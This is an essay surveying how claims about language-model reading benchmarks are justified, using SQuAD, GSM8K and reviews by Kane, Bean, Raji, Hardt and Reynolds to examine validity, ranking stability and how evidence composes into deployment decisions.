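
This reply answers a claim Schlangen doesn't make, that written tests can't be informative about machines. It also accepts his main point, that the link between a written test and wider language use needs separate evidence when a program takes the test. So far that evidence is thin for reading. Zhu's correlations don't come from reading tests, and they partly reflect newer models doing better at everything. Three factors clearly improved the prediction for every economic benchmark except τ²-Bench, which tests conversational agents.

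## How a claim about a benchmark is justified, and how often it is

It takes several inferences to get from a score on a written test to the claim that a program reads well, and more to get to a decision to rely on the program. The psychometrician Michael Kane devised the validity argument, a way of setting out such inferences so that others can check them one by one. Like Messick, he evaluates the interpretation of scores rather than the test itself.

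Each inference in a validity argument has a warrant, the rule that permits it, and backing, the evidence for that rule. When a program answers "gravity" and gets a point, the marker infers that it found the right information. The warrant is that answers matching the key are correct, and the backing might be that several people checked the key. The claim that a program comprehends text requires more inferences than the claim that it outscores another program on SQuAD, which requires only a few.

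Sugawara and Tsugita adapt Kane's method to language tests. They divide the argument into six inferences and add a checklist of 16 questions for people who make or use a test. The table gives the questions in shortened form.

| Inference | From | To | Checklist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The kind of reading of interest | The program's answers on the test | Are the tasks and domain described in detail? Do labels show which knowledge and skills each item needs? Did experts review the items? |
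| Evaluation | The answers | The observed score | Are there separate measures for subtasks? Are the items hard enough, and do they separate systems? |
| Generalisation | The observed score | The score expected on parallel tests | Could others repeat the data collection and baselines? Does the test deal with disagreement among annotators? Are results statistically significant? |
| Explanation | The expected score | The ability | Does the design limit shortcuts? If there is a training set, do some test items differ from it systematically? Does anyone control difficulty? |
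| Extrapolation | The ability | Performance on related tasks | Can users compare results with related tasks and datasets? Are there basic tasks as a sanity check? |
| Utilisation | That performance | A decision | Does the test encourage useful systems? Does it discourage harmful social biases? Does it encourage resistance to hostile inputs? |

### SQuAD, one inference at a time

Domain definition requires the test to call on the important skills of the domain. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled a sample of SQuAD questions by the reasoning they required, such as recognising a synonym or combining sentences. They had no labels for reasoning about time or causes, which Dunietz and colleagues consider basic to understanding a story. Sugawara and Tsugita propose that researchers who study human reading review the items to find such gaps. This gap matters less if the claim is only that a program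 can answer factual questions about encyclopedia articles.

Evaluation turns answers into a score. SQuAD's metrics, exact match and F1, are public and easy to reproduce, but they don't score each skill separately. Researchers have since used item response theory to identify which SQuAD 2 questions distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, and which have answer keys that look suspicious.

The evidence is strongest for generalisation. Rajpurkar and colleagues described their procedure, so Miller and colleagues could repeat it. Models did almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions, but not on product reviews. There is no estimate of the uncertainty in the human score, but we can roughly estimate a program's. If a program gets 80% of 10,000 independent questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Many SQuAD questions share a paragraph, so the true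 figure is probably higher. When a program first passed people on SQuAD 2, a test of similar size, the margin was 0.02 points, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference.

Explanation is the inference from a score to comprehension. The argument fails at this step, at least for the older models that Jia and Liang misled with irrelevant sentences. SQuAD's makers also did not control what made a question difficult, and Sugawara and Tsugita warn that simply collecting questions that programs get wrong does not solve this problem.

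Researchers would support extrapolation by showing that programs that do well on SQuAD also do well on similar datasets, and on basic tasks such as recognising names and working out who did what to whom. Sugawara and Tsugita call these comparisons optional, since one test set cannot realistically contain many different tasks. Test makers can reasonably leave them out, but anyone who claims that a program reads well outside the test needs this evidence, even if someone else collects it.

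Utilisation concerns decisions about the system. A company choosing a program would want to know its size, speed and energy use as well as its accuracy. SQuAD also does not cover social bias or deliberate attacks, though other researchers later studied both in question answering.

The number of questions a dataset satisfies, out of sixteen, does not establish whether it measures what it claims. A dataset could satisfy fifteen and still reward word matching. In Kane's words, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Sugawara and Tsugita accept that one test may not be able to satisfy every question. For example, varied items may be harder to mark reliably. They recommend using the checklist to see which evidence is missing.

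### How often benchmark makers justify their claims

To find out what benchmark makers usually do, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, collected 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The articles were from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", then used GPT-4o mini to remove irrelevant articles, which left 522. A team of 29 experts identified 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded how each one defined, measured and defended what it tested.

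| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared themselves with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Made a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

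The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition.

Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles awkward ones. School reading exams carry a similar risk because they leave out what every pupil finds obvious.

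The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it includes authors who argued that their tasks came from real work or that their design captured what users want. These are reasons to take a benchmark seriously, but a validity argument in Kane's sense needs backing for every inference. Authors who say nothing about validity may still have made a good test. The team's public summary, also called *Measuring what matters*, goes beyond the review when it states that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The review shows that many authors did not justify their claims, but it does not show that those claims were false.

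The percentages depend on judgement. When a second expert coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, this would mean two experts gave the same answer about 76% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.524). Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain why so many more benchmarks had definitions than statistics.

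The automatic screening may have removed some relevant articles, since it had an F1 of 84% against human decisions on 50 articles. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. This omission matters more now that developers present most of their comparisons in press releases and blog posts, as *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports. SQuAD and RACE are too old for the review to include, so its figures describe the field's recent practice rather than the classic reading tests.

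Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure nothing else. If items need another skill, such as producing a strict answer format, test that skill on its own.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, and check their quality.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
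5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining each choice, from the definition to the score.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its makers attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would label how much of each skill a problem requires, since a wrong answer could come from misreading the problem or from faulty reasoning. They approve of writing new problems and reporting variation over repeated runs, but find no error analysis and no secret items. Models have scored markedly lower on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into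 their training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

### Do practitioners agree on what a task means?

Two people may reject the same benchmark for different reasons. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it. Someone who thinks reading includes the use of factual knowledge will object to a test built entirely from fictional passages. Another critic may accept the passages but object to scoring the answers with F1, and better scoring would resolve only that second objection.

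The researchers surveyed 46 practitioners, 32 of whom described themselves as academic researchers, about eight language tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated how clear and consistent each task's definition was. No task got a 6 from everyone. Natural language inference and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable) seemed less clearly defined than machine translation, and their ratings ranged from 2 to 6.

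Participants generally gave better ratings to a task's benchmarks when they considered the task clearly defined. The link was weak for scoring methods, and practitioners considered translation well defined but its scoring methods poor. Some participants may also have rated a benchmark lower only because they found its task unclear.

The survey is weaker evidence of disagreement than it may appear. Few ratings were below 4. Participants also rated the clarity of definitions without giving their own, so two people who both answered 6 could have had different tasks in mind. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also compared the articles that introduced the benchmarks participants mentioned most often. For each task, their authors claimed to test overlapping but often different capabilities.

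They add that a benchmark can change what people think a task is. SQuAD arguably shifted the meaning of "question answering" from an open-ended search for information towards answering questions about a given passage. If practitioners now agree that SQuAD is a good test of question answering, they may agree partly because they learned the term's meaning from SQuAD.

### Can any dataset measure language understanding?

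Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, doubt that any dataset could justify the broadest claims. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that a benchmark of general language understanding is as impossible as such a museum, because any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context.

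Raji and colleagues trace modern benchmarks to shared contests of the 1980s in speech recognition and machine translation. These were specific jobs, so people could check whether the test resembled the job. GLUE and SuperGLUE present their collections of tasks as general-purpose evaluations, although general language understanding is not a specific job. Raji and colleagues object that no theory of language determined which tasks belonged, and that such collections were assembled from what was easily available. SuperGLUE selected tasks partly by whether they were difficult for BERT, which supports the objection.

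The finite size of a dataset proves less than Raji and colleagues suggest. School exams are finite too, and a sample can support a conclusion about an unlimited set of questions if someone has defined the set and drawn the sample properly. Burges's definition of comprehension supplies such a set for reading, but SQuAD's workers wrote whatever questions occurred to them. The questions of Dunietz and colleagues come closer to systematic sampling, though only for stories. A test built that way could support the claim that a program follows short stories, but not that it understands language, and on this point Raji and colleagues seem right. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful for other purposes.

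### Is a reliable ranking enough?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks but thinks benchmarks drove progress anyway. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists those criticisms, including that scores mislead when people compare humans with machines, and then writes, "All of this is true." He explains the progress, both there and in his 2026 book of almost the same title, by arguing that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the scores.

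His evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the leading models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, whereas accuracy generally changes even between similar datasets. Researchers in the field also mostly use rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result. Hardt calls this custom the "iron rule".

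Hardt does not think stability alone makes a ranking adequate. His department's page, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats both the validity and the reliability of rankings as things to explain, and he thinks language models have put both in doubt. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in its introduction to an interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

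One of Hardt's reasons is that developers train language models on different and often unknown data. A worse model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. His essay proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

Another reason is that researchers now run language models on many tests at once, and when they combine the results, the order of two programs can depend on which others are ranked with them. Suppose program A comes first and B second on two reading tests, and B comes first and A second on a third. Adding up the places gives A 4 and B 5, so A leads. Then two more programs are added that are worse than B on every test but beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's total is now 6 and B's is still 5, so B leads, although neither program's answers have changed.

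The last reason is that models are becoming too good for people to mark. Developers use other models as judges, but these favour their own answers. When the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

SQuAD fits Hardt's account of the earlier period well, since the order of models hardly changed on questions about Amazon reviews. But the same shortcuts may have worked on those questions too. The stable order is therefore good evidence that models with higher SQuAD scores are better at questions of this kind, but only weak evidence that they comprehend more.

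Applied to SQuAD, Hardt's remedy would fine-tune every model on the training set, whereas Linzen would have fine-tuned none of them. Hardt's approach would make the comparison fairer, but it would also teach every model the crowdworkers' habits, so the scores would be harder to interpret as comprehension.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that Raji's side and Hardt's are discussing different uses of benchmarks. A developer can use a score as a compass, to see whether a change has improved a model, or someone can use it as a certificate that a system is ready for use. If the score misleads a developer, the result is usually some wasted training, but a misleading certificate can harm people who had no say in the test. A company can try out a system before relying on it, but a regulator often has to decide without a trial.

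This explains much of the dispute. An insurer could reasonably use a reading benchmark to pick three programs to try on its letters, but letting the winner handle insurance claims unsupervised on that evidence alone would be reckless. A researcher who says that a program comprehends text is making a claim about the program, not deciding whether to use it. That claim still needs the explanation step of Kane's argument, which neither a stable ranking nor a successful trial supplies.

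### When sound studies do not add up

Suppose that researchers have supported every step of an argument separately. The whole may still fail, according to Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences,

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good grounds for C₁ and for C₂ do not guarantee good grounds for making one inference after the other. To check whether two inferences can be joined, Reynolds describes each study by the object it evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the end of one study differs from the start of the next in any of these, someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter.

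The evidence on SQuAD shows how easily such gaps arise. Miller and colleagues, Jia and Liang, and Rodriguez and colleagues each tested a different set of systems, and Rodriguez and colleagues used SQuAD 2. Their results are informative, but none concerns a current model prompted without fine-tuning. A person could use these studies to answer most of the checklist and still have no argument about any particular program.

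Some sellers of legal research tools, for example, advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of the products. The sellers had assumed that reliable sources would produce accurate answers, without testing that assumption.

A chain can fail even when the studies match in all five respects. For example, staff might review the answers that two programs give to questions about insurance letters. One study might find that the program with the higher benchmark score makes fewer errors, and another that reviewers catch 80% of errors overall. The numbers below are invented.

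| Per 1,000 answers | Errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors left if 80% are caught | Errors actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring program | 200 | 190 | 40 | 10 |
| Higher-scoring program | 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Both studies are correct, since reviewers catch 240 of the 300 errors. But the weaker program makes obvious mistakes, such as giving a name when the question asks for a date, while the stronger one makes plausible mistakes that reviewers miss. If reviewers never spoil a right answer, the chance that an error remains is

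P(error remains | program) = P(error | program) × P(missed | error, program)

The second study gives only an average across both programs of the probability that an error is missed, P(missed | error), and using that average puts the programs in the wrong order. The benchmark ranked them correctly by their own errors, so a reliable ranking does not prevent this mistake.

Reynolds accepts that the principle fills no gap in Kane's theory, because a complete validity argument would already state how its steps join. He offers it as a procedure for cases where developers, researchers and customers each produce part of the evidence and nobody checks the whole. When Kane remarks on the weakest link, he assumes that the links form a chain, and Reynolds wants people to check that first.

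The procedure also affects what developers should publish. In one set of 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks, researchers added irrelevant text to the items. In the median comparison, scores on individual items changed by an average of 6.8 percentage points, ignoring direction. Gains on some items cancelled losses on others, so the median change in average score was only 0.7 points. An insurer whose letters resemble the items on which a model did worse could learn of the problem only from results for individual items.

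The insurer could also test both programs on a sample of its own letters and count the errors left after review. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result replaces the benchmark in the argument instead of confirming it. In the invented example, the insurer would choose the program with the lower benchmark score, without needing to decide whether either program comprehends what it reads.
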